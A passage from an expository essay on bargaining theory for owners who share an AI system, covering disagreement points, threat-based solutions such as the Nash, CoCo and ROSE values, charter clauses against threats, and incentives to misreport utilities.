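According to Critch, the easiest of several open problems is accounting for each side's best alternative to a deal. If two nations could each build a system, the natural alternative is to build them separately. But they might also interfere with each other's systems or fight over them, or both might fail to build one.

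Suppose that, without a deal, A could break into B's small machine and gain 16% of a full unit of capacity, leaving B with 9%, which is worth √0.09 = 0.3 to B. The table shows how this and other possibilities affect the Nash split.

| What happens without a deal | Fallbacks of A and B | A's share under Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company has an AI | 0, 0 | 66.7% |
| B builds alone and A leaves it in peace | 0, 0.5 | 41.1% |
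| B builds alone and A takes over most of the machine | 0.16, 0.3 | 59.2% |
| A fight destroys whatever B builds | 0, 0 | 66.7% |
| A coin toss decides who controls the shared machine | 0.5, 0.5 | 63.1% |

The economist James Buchanan would start from the third row, where each side does the best it can for itself without cooperating. Harsanyi preferred the threat point, where the parties choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) rejects both. He argues that the initial position must exclude any advantage that one party gets by making another worse off. He calls this the proviso and derives it from John Locke's demand that people who take things from nature leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the example, the proviso would protect B's machine, so the companies would start from the second row. A's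 ability to break in would otherwise give it another 18 percentage points of the shared capacity.

Gauthier's reason for the proviso, quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?*, is that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". He also makes the practical argument that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideology, historical accident or one side's better technology. That seems a real danger for a shared AI. If A gets 59% because it is good at breaking into B's systems, B will want to renegotiate as soon as B's security improves.

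The proviso may not give B a right to its machine in the first place. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that Gauthier's derivation of property rights fails, and that his principles give people wide liberties to use physical materials but few rights against interference by others. If so, owners who want the second row would do better to rely on property law, or on an explicit agreement about who owns what, than on the proviso alone.

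The economist József Sákovics starts from how a fight over any given set of outcomes would end. The parties then reach the final agreement through a series of partial ones. Suppose a fight over $100 million would waste half the money and leave A with $30 million and B with $20 million. They can agree on these amounts at once, which leaves $50 million to argue about. A fight over that would give A another $15 million and B another $10 million, so they agree on those amounts as well. If they continue in this way, A ends up with $60 million and B with $40 million. The relative strength of the two sides determines the split, and the amount a fight would waste doesn't affect it.

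*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses a coin toss instead of a fixed disagreement point. If the players can't agree, one of them, chosen at random, picks the outcome, subject to one restriction. Co-owners could use this rule for deadlocks. Their fallbacks would then not depend on what either can build alone, but only if neither can leave with their own resources.

### Being better off than without a deal, or than before

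A party's no-interaction baseline, a term from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), is what it would have if the other party were absent. Its disagreement point is what it would have if the other party were present and the talks failed. When one party can harm the other, the weaker party's disagreement point can be far below its baseline, and bargaining guarantees it only the disagreement point.

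In Mohseni's model, humanity and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and a payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If bargaining fails, they lose part of that payoff, perhaps in a war or because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. With AI, a share x of the resources gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how much more productive AI makes resources in human hands.

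Suppose s = 3, and humans would lose half their earlier payoff if talks failed. They need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, but would accept anything above 13%. Mohseni proves that if the AI doesn't care about humans, their share falls towards 13% as its bargaining power grows, unless it has to leave them more to keep them productive. The resulting agreement can be peaceful, efficient and better for both sides than failed talks, yet still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

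Such an AI also can't gain from giving humans more than their help is worth. With these numbers, trade can leave both sides above their baselines only if the AI would lose more than a third of its output without human cooperation. This threshold doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises its output by the same proportion with or without humans.

A weaker co-owner can end up worse off than if the stronger one didn't exist. Suppose B alone would run its small machine and have a utility of 0.5, but a fight with A would leave both companies with nothing. Suppose also that A's greater bargaining power gives it an exponent of 80 in Nash's product, against 20 for B. B then gets a ninth of the shared machine and a utility of 0.33. It would accept this because the alternative is 0.

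Mohseni uses the disagreement point to predict the agreement and the baseline to judge it, without claiming that the baseline is the right standard of fairness. An arbiter could go further and use Gauthier's initial position in Nash's formula. In the break-in example, this gives A 41%. A could get 59% by bargaining from its real position, but 41% is much better than the 16% it would have without a deal. So an arbiter can use a fair starting point instead of the real one, as long as the result leaves everyone above their real fallback.

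In Mohseni's model, each side's baseline is what it would get if it had all the resources and the other side weren't there. If A and B both used this baseline for a single supply of chips, each would have a baseline of 1, and no split could give both that much. They would first have to agree on which chips each could have bought without the other.

### An alternative that B can only get by leaving

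Even if everyone agrees that B could get 0.5 alone, it may be wrong to put this number into Nash's formula. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) notes that talks can fail because someone walks out, an outside event ends them, or they go on forever. In its model of alternating offers, the option of walking out affects the deal only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying.

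With both fallbacks at 0, the Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the capacity and B a utility of 0.577. If B threatens to leave for an option worth 0.5, A can ignore the threat and keep the same share, because B would do worse by leaving. If B could get 0.7 elsewhere, A would have to match it, and A's share would fall to 51%. Using 0.7 as B's fallback in Nash's formula would instead give A only 27%.

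The 0.5 does matter if B receives it while the talks continue. Binmore and colleagues compare this to wage bargaining during a strike, where the relevant fallback is what each side lives on until the strike ends. So A gets 41% if B already runs a small machine during the talks, assuming both companies are equally patient, but 67% if B would have to abandon the talks to build one.

An outside event, such as a regulator forbidding the joint project, is an intermediate case. B's 0.5 is then multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which such events occur and ρ is the rate at which the companies discount the future. If the two rates are equal, B's fallback in the formula is 0.25 and A gets 56%.

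Some experimental evidence supports treating the option to leave as only a lower limit on what a party receives. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that this prediction performed well against the conventional one, which uses the outside option as the fallback. But the theory assumes that a party must hear an offer from the other side before it can leave. If a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, the model has several equilibria, and in some of them the threat to leave works. The companies would therefore need to know when a party can leave the talks before they could say what B's alternative is worth.

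### When two owners can make a deal without the third

With three owners, each one's fallback also depends on whether the other two would cooperate. In Treutlein's example of two owners who can cooperate at a third's expense, owners 1 and 2 each choose among three plans. An owner that pursues its own goal produces 5 for itself and, as a side effect, 5 for owner 3. An owner that chooses the joint plan produces 4 each for owners 1 and 2 and nothing for owner 3. An owner that chooses the general plan produces 3 each for owners 1 and 2 and 6 for owner 3. Owner 3 also produces 5 for itself.

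If all three owners act alone, they get 5, 5 and 15. If owners 1 and 2 both choose the general plan, the payoffs are 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone. Nash's rule selects this outcome if the fallbacks are 5, 5 and 15. But owners 1 and 2 can get 8 each from the joint plan, which leaves owner 3 with 5, so they would do better by leaving any agreement that gives owner 3 at least its fallback of 15.

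Owner 3's fallback of 15 assumes that the other two owners will act separately if the three-way talks fail. Treutlein takes this as strong evidence against using the uncooperative outcome as the disagreement point. He suggests assuming instead that the others may form any group and choose any plan that is efficient for that group. An owner's fallback is then the best it can do against whichever of these plans is worst for it. Requiring efficiency excludes pure threats, which are plans chosen only to hurt someone else. Under this rule, each owner's fallback is 5.

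Treutlein proves that, when each owner's utility is the sum of what every owner does for it, some agreement always gives each owner at least this fallback and gives no group a reason to leave. Here, an agreement that gives the owners 8, 8 and 5 does both. But the owners can still end up with an unstable agreement if they apply Nash's rule from these fallbacks, although Treutlein says that his disagreement point guarantees stability. Each time one of the first two owners switches from the joint plan to the general plan, both of them lose 1 and owner 3 gains 6. After t switches, the gains over the fallbacks are 3 − t, 3 − t and 6t, and Nash's rule selects t = 1, where their product is largest. The owners then get 7, 7 and 11, but the first two would rather leave together and get 8 each. To guarantee stability, the consortium would also have to rule out agreements that some group would leave.

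## Can an owner gain influence by threatening the others?

The pure threats that Treutlein's rule excludes can greatly improve the threatener's outcome. Suppose that if talks between A and B fail, A can leak B's trade secrets, which would give B a utility of −1 and A a utility of 0. If B believes that A would do it, the fallbacks change from (0, 0) to (0, −1). The Nash solution then maximizes (1 − s²)(s + 1), where s = √(1−x) is B's utility, so s = 1/3. A's share of the capacity rises from 66.7% to 88.9% without A having to leak anything.

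A counter-threat can undo most of this. If B could do equal damage to A, the fallbacks would be (−1, −1) and A would get 69.9%.

### Choosing a fallback for its effect on the talks

Nash's original theory took the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to situations in which threats play a role. *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (Mao, 1993) describes the extended model as having two stages. First, each player commits to a threat, an act it must carry out if they fail to agree. Then each player demands a certain utility.

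In the second stage, the players reach the Nash solution, measured from the utilities they would get if both carried out their threats. Since that solution is always on the Pareto frontier, any threat that improves A's deal worsens B's. The players' interests in the first stage are therefore directly opposed, even though both want an agreement. The threat point is the pair of fallback utilities at which neither player could get a better deal by switching threats. Nash proved that it exists and is unique for two players. Treutlein expects that one also exists for larger groups, but that it may not be unique.

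An owner can gain influence by threatening an act that would hurt both owners. In the case where B has a small machine of its own, worth 0.5 to B, A gets 41.1% of the shared machine. Suppose A could wreck B's machine, but doing so would lower A's own utility by 0.1. If A threatens to do this unless they reach an agreement, the fallbacks become −0.1 for A and 0 for B, and A's share rises to 63.3%.

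An owner can use the implied weights to tell which threats would help it. Nash's weights are the inverses of the owners' gains, so the two owners' weighted gains are equal. If a threat lowers both fallbacks by equal weighted amounts, the weighted gains stay equal and the solution doesn't change. A small threat therefore helps A if B's weighted loss is larger than A's. In the example, the weight ratio of B to A starts at 1.54, so a small threat helps A if A would lose less than about one and a half units of utility for each unit B loses.

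Nash (1950), in an earlier paper also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, explains that the solution follows either from a model of the negotiation or from axioms. Treutlein lists the two axioms that deal with threats. Under the first, taking some threats away from a player can't increase what that player gets. Under the second, for each player, there is some way to limit both sides to a single threat each without increasing what that player gets. Most of the later argument is about whether to accept the first axiom, even though it looks harmless.

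### When the owners can pay each other

The arithmetic is simpler if the owners care only about money, value every dollar equally and can make side payments. Let T be the most they can earn together, and let a and b be their fallbacks. With equal bargaining weights, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, so A gets

a + (T − a − b)/2 = T/2 + (a − b)/2,

and B gets T/2 − (a − b)/2. Each owner receives half the total, plus or minus half the difference between the fallbacks.

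Suppose A and B can earn $10 million together and $3 million each without a deal. They agree to take $5 million each. Now A finds a way to sabotage B that would leave A with $2 million and B with a loss of $1 million. A's fallback is now $3 million better than B's, so A gets $6.5 million and B gets $3.5 million. Carrying out the sabotage would cost A $1 million, but having the option earns A an extra $1.5 million. A's share rises by 50 cents for every dollar the sabotage would cost B and falls by 50 cents for every dollar it would cost A.

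The victim can even end up worse off than if nobody had tried to cooperate. In an example of Treutlein's, without side payments, player 1 chooses between two plans and player 2 among three. The table gives their utilities, with player 1's first. (The labels are added here, and Treutlein's text has the players the wrong way round.)

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 looks after itself | Player 2 is hostile |
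|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 looks after itself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement, both players look after themselves and get 3 each. If they bargained from those payoffs, Nash's rule would give them 4 each. But player 2 can threaten to be hostile, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6. Player 1's best reply is still to look after itself, so the threat point is (−3, 2).

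From that point, Nash's rule gives player 1 a gain of 5.5 and player 2 a gain of 2.75, which Treutlein reports as the solution. In the original units, the players get 2.5 and 4.75, so player 1 does worse than the 3 it would get without bargaining or threats.

### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) generalizes the money formula. It splits any two-player game into a cooperative part, in which both players receive the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, in which each receives half of its lead over the other. Each player's cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value is the best result in the cooperative part plus that player's result in the competitive part, where each tries only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

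Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If both go to the same place, they split its customers equally. The best total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, so the cooperative part is worth $340 to each. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100. Half of that difference, $100, is added to vendor 1's $340 and subtracted from vendor 2's, so the CoCo value is $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. To reach these amounts, vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160.

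Neither vendor is making a threat here, since both would have gone to the beach anyway. But suppose vendor 2 gains a way to drive every customer away from both places. It can then threaten to leave both vendors with no earnings. This removes vendor 1's lead, so each vendor gets $340, which is $100 more than vendor 2 got without the threat.

When the owners can pay each other, they can't avoid this by choosing a different bargaining rule. Kalai and Kalai's longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), shows that for two players with side payments, the main theories in which players choose their threats, including those of Nash, Raiffa and Selten, give the same result as the CoCo value. The theory requires binding agreements and risk-neutral players, so it doesn't apply to B, who has a square-root utility.

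Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to any number of players in 1963. When side payments are possible, we can calculate the result by setting each group of owners against the rest. A group's margin is how far ahead of the others it can finish when both sides try to maximize their lead. To find an owner's payment, we average the margins of all the groups of each size that include the owner, and then average over the sizes. This payment is a form of the Shapley value.

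Suppose A, B and C can earn $30 million together and nothing otherwise. The whole group's margin is 30 and every other margin is 0, so each owner gets $10 million. Then C learns how to sabotage any owners it chooses, which would cost C $3 million and each victim $6 million. Alone, C can get a margin of 9, because it loses 3 while the other two lose 12 between them. With a partner, C can get a margin of 3, because the pair loses 3 while the remaining owner loses 6. C's payment rises to (9 + 3 + 30)/3 = $14 million, and A and B fall to $8 million each.

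Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) give axioms for this value in *Cooperative Strategic Games*. A group has an effective threat if its margin is positive, and one axiom requires equal payments if no group has an effective threat. The value also counts what spoilers lose by carrying out their threats, which is why C gains less than the $6 million loss it can inflict on each victim. In the 2021 version of the paper, they note that economists have rarely applied the value, partly because the older definition was hard to compute.

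### Should a new option ever hurt its owner?

Diffractor accepts the CoCo value for hot-dog vendors but not for richer settings, objecting in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the rule rewards people for inventing ever nastier ways to hurt each other. If you acquire an option that is worth nothing to you but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it. Companies that expected to divide an AI's benefits this way would have good reason to build up their capacity for sabotage before the talks.

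Only the CoCo value satisfies Kalai and Kalai's axioms for two players, so anyone who rejects it has to give up one of the axioms. Diffractor gives up monotonicity, which requires that gaining an option never make a player worse off. Monotonicity is nearly the same as Nash's axiom about removing threats.

Diffractor explains how the proof uses this axiom. Suppose A has only one act, the one that gives it the largest lead, and B has an added button that produces the CoCo split at once. B can't do better against A's act, so B presses the button. By monotonicity, giving A back its other acts can't make A worse off. Removing B's button then changes nothing, because the button was redundant. A must therefore still get at least its CoCo value. The same argument works for B, and since the two values add up to the whole total, each owner gets exactly its CoCo value.

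Diffractor objects to the step where A gets its other acts back. You might well pay somebody who was going to hurt you through no choice of their own, but it doesn't follow that you should pay somebody who could choose not to hurt you. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver will. If we install a steering wheel in that car, the other driver can reasonably demand that they take turns swerving. Being able to steer leaves the first driver worse off, which seems right.

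Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity as a way for an arbiter to encourage players to reveal their options, because revealing them raises the total the players can achieve. That is a good reason when the options are useful, like the engineers' way of reusing A's results. But sabotage adds nothing to the total, so there is no similar reason to encourage owners to reveal that option.

### A fallback that each side would really carry out

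Diffractor's first alternative is to count a fallback only if each side would want to carry it out after the talks had failed. In the $10 million example, A would not want to sabotage B at that point, because doing so would leave A with $2 million instead of $3 million. The fallbacks therefore stay at (3, 3) and the split at (5, 5).

The formal version uses a correlated equilibrium. A shared random signal, like a traffic light, recommends an action to each player. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no player can do better by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. The owners agree on such an equilibrium as their fallback, calculate what each would get from it, and split the surplus above those amounts equally. Diffractor prefers this to a Nash equilibrium, in which the players act independently, partly because a correlated equilibrium is much easier to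 compute.

Usually, though, there are many such equilibria. Suppose that without a deal, A and B must each decide whether to build a data centre on the same small power grid. If only one builds, it gets $4 million and the other gets $1 million. If both build, the grid fails and they get nothing. If neither does, each gets $3 million. "A builds and B holds back" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If a deal would give them $10 million to divide, using the first equilibrium as the fallback gives A $6.5 million, and using the second gives A $3.5 million. This is the same unequal split that sabotage produced, but now the owners disagree about which fallback is the natural one. Tossing a coin to choose between the two is also a correlated equilibrium and leads to an equal split, but the definition gives no reason to prefer it.

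With more than two owners, it is also unclear what a group of them could get on its own, because that depends on whether the other owners would work together, act separately or fight among themselves. Diffractor calls the proposal fairly dissatisfying but is confident that it addresses the right problem.

Some readers weren't convinced that the threats it excludes are empty. One commenter on Diffractor's post argued that an agent can choose its whole policy in advance. In a game of chicken, committing to drive straight ahead may be the best policy because others will then swerve, and an agent that reasons this way would stick to it even after talks failed. The same commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. But nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevents, so the owners would have to rely on cases where agreement failed.

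This seems the right practical test, but the proposal still fails in some cases. If A has a record of carrying out threats even when doing so hurts A, B would be unwise to bargain as though A would act only in its own best interest.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's second alternative, which Treutlein suggests reviewing, is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. Each owner tries to extract as much surplus as it can from an opponent who simply responds in its own interest, instead of trying to end up ahead of the other owner as under the CoCo value.

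With two owners, there are two "initiative games". In one, A moves first and commits to an act. B would normally respond with whatever is best for B, so A gives B just enough to choose the response that maximizes their joint total instead, and keeps the rest. A picks the act that lets it keep the most. B can then propose the best plan overall, as long as A still receives that amount, and B takes whatever is left. In the other game, B moves first and the roles are swapped. The ROSE value is the average of the two results.

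The table extends the $10 million example. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in millions of dollars, before any side payments.

| | B does its part | B works alone | B does A's bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does its part | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 1 |
| A works alone | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A sabotages B whatever happens | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| A sabotages B unless B does A's bidding | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 8, 1 |

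We leave out the last row for now. If A moves first, it does best by doing its part. B's most selfish response is to do its part too, which gives B 5, so A can keep 5 of the 10. If A commits to sabotage, the total is only 1 and B's best response gives B −1, so A can keep just 2. The result is the same when B moves first, and the ROSE value is (5, 5). The CoCo value is (6.5, 3.5), because sabotage puts A ahead by 3.

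Unconditional sabotage fails because it lowers B's payoff by the same amount whether or not B cooperates. A needs to give B less in return for cooperation, but there is also less for A to extract. Diffractor proves more generally that giving every player buttons that destroy other players' payoffs, at no loss to the player using them and regardless of what anyone else does, does not change anyone's ROSE value.

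Conditional threats still work. If we include the last row, A can commit to sabotage unless B does what A wants. B's best response is then to obey and get 1, which leaves A with 8. B can offer to do its normal part instead, but it must still give A 8, so it keeps only 2. When B moves first, each still gets 5. The average over the two orders is 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B, the same as the CoCo value.

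The ROSE value does limit what an owner can gain by threatening greater harm. If the sabotage would leave B with −20 instead of −1, the CoCo value is 16 for A and −6 for B, while the ROSE value is still (6.5, 3.5). Under ROSE, the threatener gains in proportion to what it can get from the victim's obedience, regardless of how much harm it threatens. Owners therefore have less reason to make their threats more destructive, but they still have a reason to make them more selective.

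Resisting threats in this way can leave an owner with almost no reward for a useful contribution. Suppose B has data that would earn A $10 million, and B loses nothing by sharing it. The CoCo value splits the money equally, since B could withhold the data. The ROSE value treats withholding it much like a threat. B has no selfish reason to refuse, so A needs to pay B almost nothing. One reader objected that a baker would likewise get only a cent for a loaf already baked, and answered that the baker should agree on the price before baking. An owner who is about to collect data or build chips for a joint AI would also need to agree on payment first.

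For more than two owners, the rule averages over every possible order in which they could move. This always gives each owner at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. Diffractor's first attempt, which combined the two-player results with the Shapley value, could leave an owner with less than that.

Diffractor also applies the idea to bargains without money. A ROSE point on the frontier makes the owners' weighted concessions from their best cases equal, whereas Nash's solution makes their weighted gains over their fallbacks equal. For A and B with fallbacks of 0, the ROSE point gives A 5/9 of the capacity. A gives up 0.444 and B gives up 0.333, but B's weight is 4/3 of A's, so the weighted concessions are equal. The fallbacks matter only if they change an owner's best case.

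We can now compare how four rules respond when A threatens to leak B's secrets.

| Rule | A's share without the threat | A's share with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 75% |
| Relative utilitarian bargaining | 75% | 93.75% |
| ROSE | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The leak doesn't change the ROSE point because A could never have asked for more than the whole machine. But B's small machine had limited what A could demand, so if A threatens to destroy it, A's share at the ROSE point rises from 40% to 55.6%.

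Some frontiers have several ROSE points, so the owners may still have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor suggests applying the rule repeatedly to the remaining disagreement until only tiny differences are left. A reader objected that this process never quite reaches the frontier, and that one obstinate player could threaten to destroy everything over the last tiny difference. Diffractor replied that you can't stop someone from behaving this way, but you can try to make sure they don't gain by it.

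### Who could carry out a costly threat?

Nash assumes that players must carry out their threats. Mao points out that committing to a threat is voluntary in principle. A gains nothing by spending $1 million on sabotage after the talks have failed, and B can foresee this. Treutlein therefore doubts that the threat point suits bargaining between people who can't credibly commit.

Owners can sometimes bind themselves in other ways. A could deposit a little over $1 million with a third party and forfeit the money if it didn't carry out its threat. A state could pass a law that requires retaliation. Either A or a state could hand the decision to software that the other side can inspect but nobody can stop in time. In a long relationship, A may carry out one threat at a loss so that B will take the next one seriously.

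B can also commit to refusing threats, and it doesn't have to refuse every one to make threatening a bad idea for A. If B gives in, the sabotage threat raises A's payment from $5 million to $6.5 million, but if B refuses and A follows through, A gets only $2 million. Threatening therefore lowers A's average payment if B refuses more than a third of the time.

But refusing loses B money if A makes the threat anyway. If B refuses a third of the time, it gets $2 million on average, compared with $3.5 million if it always gives in. B therefore wants A to learn its policy before A commits to anything, whereas A wants to commit before learning B's policy. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they can end up with the outcome that neither wanted.

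Treutlein thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, and not to use a threat against them as the baseline for measuring the gains from an agreement. This policy is sensible, but it requires a way to recognize coercion. Treutlein notes that whether something is extortion or a fair trade depends on what we take to be the default outcome. For example, if A lent chips to the project and says it will take them back, B may call this a threat, while A may call it the end of a favour.

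### Could a charter rule out threats?

The owners could write into the AI's charter that it must never help one of them harm another. This would deal with threats that depend on the AI, such as using it to leak B's secrets, but not with threats A can carry out without it. The charter also can't govern the negotiations that produce it, so the owners would need a short preliminary agreement for those. They should sign it before either has invested in ways to hurt the other.

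A simple clause would apply Gauthier's proviso by fixing the fallbacks at what the owners could earn if they left each other alone. If A and B agree to bargain from (3, 3), A can't change the split by later developing a way to sabotage B. But A might still walk away from the agreement and make its threat, so the clause depends on courts or other institutions to enforce it.

Damages can deter threats even if the owners don't agree on the fallbacks. Suppose a court would make A compensate B in full for the $4 million that the sabotage costs it. The fallbacks after sabotage would then be −$2 million for A and $3 million for B. Bargaining from there would give A only $2.5 million, so A would do better not to threaten. Partial compensation can be enough, because every dollar that A pays B changes the difference between their fallbacks by two dollars. Here, compensation above $1.5 million removes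 the advantage of threatening. Companies in the same country can often rely on damages. States that share an AI usually can't, so for them the threat point may still be a fair description of what would happen.

A charter could instead ban only those acts that an owner would not choose for their own sake. This rule follows Diffractor's idea of a fallback that each side would really carry out, and it lets owners keep their ordinary alternatives. But an owner can change what it has reason to do. Suppose one of B's competitors promises A $2 million if A sabotages B. Sabotage would now bring A $4 million, more than the $3 million it gets by leaving B alone, so the charter would allow it. The fallbacks become (4, −1), and A's payment rises to $7.5 million, more than the original threat would have brought. A commenter on Diffractor's post raised the related problem that players have an incentive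 to change their preferences before bargaining starts if the fallback depends on those preferences. The charter would also have to ban side contracts like the competitor's, and the owners would need a way to detect them.

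## Can an owner gain by misreporting what it wants?

An owner that can't threaten the others may still be able to lie to them about what it wants. Nobody can observe utilities directly, so the owners have to report them, and the bargaining rules and normalizations all calculate weights from these reports. In the two-company example, the split depends on how strongly B's utility curves, which B knows better than anyone else.

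Suppose the companies use Nash's rule with fallbacks of 0. If B reports honestly, it gets a third of the capacity, which is worth √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 to it. If B claims that its utility equals its share, the AI maximizes x(1−x) and B gets half, which is worth 0.707 to it. A's utility drops from 0.667 to 0.5. All the capacity is still used, but the lie raises B's implied weight relative to A's from 1.155 to 1.41, measured on their true utility scales.

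A better rule can't remove the problem entirely. Armstrong states in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalization that leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes is immune to lying, unless it is dictatorial, meaning that one party always gets its way. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives a similar result for voting. If a voting rule can select any of three or more outcomes and doesn't use chance, either one voter decides everything or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

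A and B could avoid lies by always splitting every machine equally, since this rule doesn't depend on what they report. With a single machine, the rule is also efficient, because both companies want more capacity. But in the earlier example with two machines, each company prefers a different one. Half of each machine is worth 1.5 to either company, while each could get 2 by taking the machine it prefers. To find trades like this, the owners have to reveal something about their preferences.

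### Pretending not to mind risk

B's lie works because reporting a straight-line utility function makes B look less risk-averse, and Nash's rule gives a more risk-averse owner a worse outcome. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) notes that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler also proved this for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

If everyone knows how the owners rank the sure outcomes, each owner does best under Nash's rule by reporting the least concave utility function that fits its ranking, whatever the others report. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, credits this result partly to Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. When two owners divide a single good, both report linear utilities and split the good equally. A's true utility is already linear, so only B has to misreport.

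The result assumes that owners may report only concave functions, so they can't claim to enjoy risk. It also depends on what the owners are bargaining over. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that risk aversion need not be a disadvantage if an agreement can leave someone worse off than no deal.

For example, suppose B must give up a small machine with 16% of the shared capacity to join, and the shared machine has only a 50% chance of working. An honest B gets 81% of the shared machine under Nash's rule, because it needs a large share to make the risk worthwhile. If it claimed not to mind risk, it would get only 66%. In this case, B would do better to exaggerate its fear of risk. The economist Martin Osborne found a similar incentive in a model of haggling in which each side waits for the other to give in.

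Rausser and Simon also show that the result under Nash's rule depends on how the owners feel about bad outcomes, including a breakdown of the talks. B could report a utility that rises in a straight line until B has half the capacity and then stays flat, which amounts to claiming that anything more is useless. B would still get half.

### Claiming to need almost everything

Under range normalization, B can gain much more from a cruder lie, claiming that any share below some level c is worthless and any share of at least c is perfect. If the AI gives B exactly c, B's reported utility is 1 and A's is 1 − c, for a total of 2 − c. If A gets everything, the total is only 1. The first total is larger for every c below 1, so the AI gives B c. By claiming to need 99% of the capacity, B raises its share from 25% to 99%.

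Nash's rule gives a different result. The AI can randomize, so suppose B gets c with probability p and A gets everything otherwise. A's expected utility is 1 − cp and B's reported utility is p. Their product is largest at p = 1/(2c), or at p = 1 if c is below one half. B's expected share is therefore c if it claims to need less than half the capacity, and half if it claims to need more. With c at 99%, B gets a 50.5% chance of 99% of the capacity, which is worth 0.50 to B, less than the 0.577 it would get by reporting honestly.

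The sum of range-normalized utilities gives both companies the same weight, regardless of how much B already gets. A can lose at most 1 and B claims to gain 1, so the AI sides with B. Nash bargaining weights each company's utility by the inverse of its gain, so B's weight falls as its reported gain rises.

This guarantees A a minimum share. If gA and gB are the gains at the Nash point, the weighted total uA/gA + uB/gB is at most 2 at every feasible point. When A gets everything, the total is at least 1/gA, so gA is at least one half. A can therefore expect at least half the capacity, whatever B claims. B can expect at most half, and since B dislikes risk, no lie is worth more to it than getting half for certain.

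The guarantee fails if the AI can't randomize, because the product is then largest when B gets exactly c, just as under range normalization. The guarantee also assumes that B can't lie about its fallback. If B falsely claims to have a small machine worth 0.5 to it, Nash's rule gives B 59% of the capacity.

A can also gain from the cruder lie. If B is honest, A could claim that 75% of the capacity is perfect and anything less is worthless. Nash's rule would then give A 75%, up from 67%.

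The table gives B's true utility when A is honest. For variance normalization, every split is equally likely.

| Rule | B is honest | B claims its utility is its share | B claims to need 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Range normalization | 0.50 | every split ties | 0.99 |
| Variance normalization | 0.61 | every split ties | 0.99 |

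A lie can hurt B later if the AI keeps using the false utility function. An AI that believes B's utility equals B's share of the machine would prefer giving B a 30% chance of the whole machine to giving B a quarter of it for certain. B actually values the gamble at 0.3 and the certain quarter at 0.5. If B had instead claimed to need 99% of the machine, and the machine then lost 5% of its capacity, the AI would see no point in giving B anything. These risks give B some reason not to lie, but only if B can't correct its report after the split.

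### What happens when everyone lies

If both companies claim to need 99%, the AI can satisfy only one of them, and range normalization doesn't determine which. A coin toss for the whole machine would give each an expected utility of 0.5. An even split would be just as good for A and much better for B.

Accepting only concave reports doesn't protect an honest A under range normalization, because B can report a utility that rises in a straight line to 1 at c and then stays flat. Each unit of capacity up to c then adds 1/c to B's reported utility, more than the 1 it adds to A's, so B still gets c.

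But A can now protect itself by claiming it has no use for more than half the capacity. Each unit of its first half is then worth 2. To get more than half, B would have to claim that more than half the units are worth at least 2 each, which would put its utility above the maximum of 1. If both companies use this defence, each gets half.

Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* proves a more general result for owners who divide several goods and may report only concave utilities. The division they would reach by buying the goods at market prices with equal budgets is also an equilibrium of the reporting game. Sobel's earlier paper, *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), had already shown this for a class of two-person rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules.

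The two-machine example shows why this works under Nash's rule. If A claims to value both machines equally, the rule guarantees it half of its best case, which is one machine's worth of capacity. B can then have any combination that adds up to one machine, as if it were shopping with the two machines at the same price. It chooses the machine it prefers. If B also claims to value them equally, A faces the same choice and takes the other machine. Both reports are false, but the companies end up with the efficient division. (Their reports leave many divisions tied, so they must also be able to say which of these they want.)

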